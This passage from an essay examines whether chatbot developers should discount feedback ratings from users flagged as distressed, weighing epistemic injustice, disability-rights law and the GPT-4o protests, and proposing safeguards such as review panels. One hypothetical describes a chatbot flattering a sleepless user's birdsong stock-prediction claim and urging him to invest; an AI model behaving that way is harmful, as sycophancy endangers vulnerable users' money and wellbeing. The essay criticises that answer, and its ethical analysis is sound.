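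*First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Slack and Barclay, 2023) discusses software that infers mental illness from data such as phone use and movement. Slack and Barclay expect some clinicians to treat the software's results as objective and a patient's denial as one more symptom. They retell the case of Andrew, a man with a history of psychosis who was held on a ward partly because staff took the suit he wore to his grandmother's funeral as a sign of grandiosity.

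A distress classifier could also treat a user's complaint as grounds for discounting it. Suppose a chatbot suggests that an excited user might be unwell, and the user angrily denies it and clicks thumbs down. The anger could raise the distress score, which would then remove the complaint. Even if the user was well, arguing further would probably raise the score again.

Some psychiatrists think this line of criticism asks clinicians to be too credulous. *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine* quotes their example of a depressed, suicidal man who denies a recent suicide attempt, although a blood test and his injuries suggest otherwise. The psychiatrists are right to doubt him, and doing so may save his life. But they have physical evidence as well as a diagnosis, they can talk to him, and their doubt leads to care. A developer has only a transcript, and doubting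 a user only reduces the weight of that user's rating in training.

### A say in a system people rely on

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law, and the convention covers mental illness. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, interprets the article very broadly. It distinguishes legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights, from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills. In its view, a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity. It rejects three grounds that states commonly use, and a developer might give a similar reason for discounting in each case:

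| Approach | The state's ground for removing legal capacity | A developer's similar reason |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The person has a diagnosed impairment | The user seems manic or depressed |
| Outcome | The person's decision seems likely to turn out badly | The user approved of a harmful answer |
| Functional | The person's decision-making skills seem deficient | The user seems unable to judge the answer |

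The committee criticizes the functional approach because it is applied to disabled people in a discriminatory way and rests on the assumption that people can accurately assess how another person's mind works. It also says police should give disabled people's complaints the same weight as anyone else's, and that a person's decision-making ability can't justify excluding them from voting or jury service.

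The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has little legal bearing on thumbs ratings. It binds states, and although the UN committee that oversees it wants them to stop private actors from interfering with legal capacity, discounting a rating doesn't take away anyone's ability to sign a contract, vote or go to court. Training a chatbot also differs from holding an election, because developers override user approval whenever a safety reward outweighs it.

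The moral argument is stronger. Users who rate a chatbot to help improve it can reasonably expect their ratings to count as much as anyone else's. Those who depend on the chatbot also have the most to lose if it changes.

Vulnerable users would lose the most influence over the conversations that matter most to them. Suppose distressed users leave half the ratings on some kind of conversation, and a perfect detector flags all of those ratings. Giving them a weight of 0.25 cuts their share of the total weight from 50 to 20 percent, and excluding them cuts it to zero. People who are not in crisis would then decide how the chatbot should talk to people in crisis. That made the answers worse in the earlier example, where suicidal users knew that a hotline number alone didn't help.

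Discounting may make a later version of the chatbot less likely to give users what they ask for, although they remain free to ask. The rule is meant to have this effect when someone wants a delusion confirmed, but it may also keep someone who wants comfort from getting a good answer.

The protests over GPT-4o show how strongly some users feel about such changes. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and some said they had lost a friend or a source of support. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. In September it began moving some sensitive conversations to a different model. Users complained that the company was treating adults like children and had not clearly told them about the switch. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

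The protesters won a reprieve in August because they could see what OpenAI had taken away. Users can't protest a discount they don't know about. A classifier for dependency might also flag many of the people who were most upset, and a company that wanted to retire a popular model could find it convenient to give their complaints less weight.

However, the protests were about which model people could use, not about how their ratings should count. Many protesters may simply have preferred GPT-4o's tone or writing, and nothing suggests they represent people with mania or psychosis. Their attachment doesn't show that the model was good for them. Apparently nobody has asked people who have recovered from mania what a developer should do with the ratings they gave while manic.

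### Inference, secrecy and the company's control

The best replies to these charges draw on practices that are more careful than using a classifier to discount ratings. A psychiatrist who doubts a patient has usually examined them, and a self-binding directive relies on the patient's own instructions. A distress classifier only infers a state from text, and its errors may affect some groups more than others. Slack and Barclay argue that an inference from digital data should at most start a conversation with the person and never be enough to justify involuntary treatment. Discounting a rating does far less harm than detaining someone, so weaker evidence may be enough, but the developer doesn't discuss the inference with the user.

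Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. The young man in Munich could at least insist on his story until someone found out it was true. A chatbot user with an equally unlikely but true story would never learn that their ratings had been discounted, so they couldn't object.

The company also chooses the conditions, threshold and weight used to discount ratings, and it has its own interests. Approval from dependent users may be good for business, while complaints about a cheap, scripted safety message may be expensive to act on. A company could therefore discount the complaints more readily than the approval. This could happen without bad intentions, because setting any threshold requires judgment, and people tend to judge in their own favor.

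### A manic user and a depressed user

In a hypothetical case, a man who has hardly slept for three days tells a chatbot that he can predict share prices from birdsong. The chatbot calls this a historic breakthrough and urges him to invest before anyone else finds out, and he gives the answer a thumbs up.

The objection is weak in this case because the user is probably mistaken about a fact, training on his approval could lead the chatbot to encourage other people in the same state, and he may well disown the rating later.

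But the developer doesn't need to know that he is manic. The chatbot praised an extraordinary claim without testing it and told him to risk his money. That would be a bad answer for a well-rested user too, even if the birdsong method turned out to work. A reviewer could reject it without making any claim about the man's mind.

Suppose a woman with depression writes that she can't see the point of going on. The chatbot replies with a standard paragraph and a hotline number. She clicks thumbs down and adds that she has already called the number and that nobody seems to be reading what she writes. The classifier correctly flags the conversation, and the developer excludes her rating.

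All three charges are strong here. Excluding her complaint doesn't protect her or anyone else. Depression doesn't stop her from recognizing a script or from reporting that she has already called. The reply was also written for people like her. Crichton and colleagues describe a stereotype of ill people as so overwhelmed by emotion that they "cannot think straight", and a rule that discards her complaint applies that stereotype to her.

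Her complaint could still be wrong. Depression can make even a good answer look hopeless, and the hotline number may have to stay for legal or safety reasons. These possibilities are reasons to check the complaint rather than discard it.

One rule for "distress" would treat these two users alike. Discounting only for mania, or only for approvals, would separate them but would fail in other cases. If the depressed woman gave a thumbs up to an answer agreeing that she was a burden to her family, the developer should not reward that answer. If the manic man complained that the chatbot gave the wrong dose for his medication, someone should look into it urgently. In all four cases, the quality of the answer matters most, and the user's state is only a clue to it.

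### Ways to give these users a say

#### Keeping complaints

The simplest remedy is to have a person read written complaints from flagged conversations, even if the ratings don't count toward the reward. This would have helped the depressed woman, whose comment explained what was wrong. To limit the loss of privacy, the feedback form should say that staff may read the comment, and reviewers should open the transcript only when they can't understand the complaint without it.

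#### Asking again after recovery

Asking the user again comes closest to what Feinberg's view requires. It also fits the position of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which wants decisions to follow a person's "will and preferences" instead of someone else's idea of their best interests. The committee allows others to rely on the best interpretation of those preferences only after significant efforts to find out what the person wants, and a developer that never asks the user has not made those efforts.

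The request could reveal that the conversation was flagged. A user who is asked about a conversation from a sleepless week in March may guess why. The developer could avoid this by also asking a random sample of other users. It should not show the old conversation until the user agrees, since rereading it could be painful.

Probably too few people would reply for the developer to correct the ratings one by one, but the replies could still help it set the weight. If recovered users withdrew 60 percent of their approvals of validating answers and other users withdrew 10 percent, the developer would have evidence for a discount. If both groups withdrew 10 percent, the case for treating them differently would be much weaker. Setting the weight this way would bring the developer closer to Fricker's standard of matching credibility to evidence.

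#### Asking in advance

A chatbot could also let users write something like a self-binding directive for their ratings. A person who knows their own warning signs might ask the developer to ignore their ratings after three nights of messaging past 2 a.m. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that the person should decide when an advance directive takes effect, and that this should not depend on an assessment that they lack mental capacity. A trigger the user chose would meet that condition.

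This option has the clearest consent, but few people would set it up, so it would hardly change the reward. It would be more useful if the setting also changed the chatbot's behavior, for example by having it suggest sleep or a call to a friend the user has named.

#### Disclosure and appeal

A developer could easily publish its general rule, including which conditions it looks for, how much weight flagged ratings lose, and how many approvals and complaints it discounts each year. Raicu notes that the subtitle of OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations advertised a 65 to 80 percent reduction in unsatisfactory responses. A company has less reason to publicize how much it discounts users' ratings, so an outside auditor should check those figures.

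Telling individual users that their ratings are discounted is more difficult. A message saying that a rating counts for less because the user seems manic could frighten someone who is manic and insult someone who isn't. If a user already believes that a company is watching them, the message would partly confirm that belief and probably harm them.

Even general disclosure could make some people hide their distress. Crichton and colleagues report that experienced psychiatric patients become reluctant to mention psychotic symptoms, because this can lead to detention and forced medication. Philosophers call a related kind of self-censorship testimonial smothering. *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences*, a plan for a 2026 review, traces the term to Kristie Dotson. Few people would hide suicidal thoughts just to keep their ratings from being discounted,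 but if they heard only that the company screens chats for mental illness, they might expect worse consequences and stop confiding in the chatbot.

An appeal also must not require users to prove that they are sane. One solution is a setting that lets anyone have all their ratings counted in full. A manic user might switch it on during an episode, so it could take effect after a month, with a reminder that lets the user change their mind. But the developer would have to hold back flagged ratings for that month and keep them linked to the user's account, which conflicts with deleting the scores immediately. Applying the setting only to future ratings would avoid this.

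#### Panels of people with lived experience

People who have been through mania, psychosis, suicidal crisis or dependency could help decide which ratings to discount, if any. They could review the classifier's written definitions, judge sample answers and set limits on the weight given to those ratings. Involving them this way would be unusual. Slack and Barclay cite a review of 132 studies of algorithmic tools in mental health care, only four of which had substantially involved people with lived experience in designing, evaluating or implementing the tool. Tahseen also considers such representation an essential safeguard when clinicians contribute to training data.

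A panel would answer the charge of exclusion better than the charge of testimonial injustice, because it would give the group a say but do nothing for an individual whose true story the classifier labeled a delusion. It would also leave out people too unwell to attend meetings. Those who did attend would disagree with one another. Some people in the Hearing Voices Network, which Slack and Barclay describe, understand their voices as a spiritual experience or a special gift, while others link them to trauma. A panel made up only of people who agreed with their psychiatrists would miss that disagreement.

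The panel should also be able to block a discounting rule, or at least publish its objections before the rule takes effect, because if it could only advise, the company would still decide whose views count.
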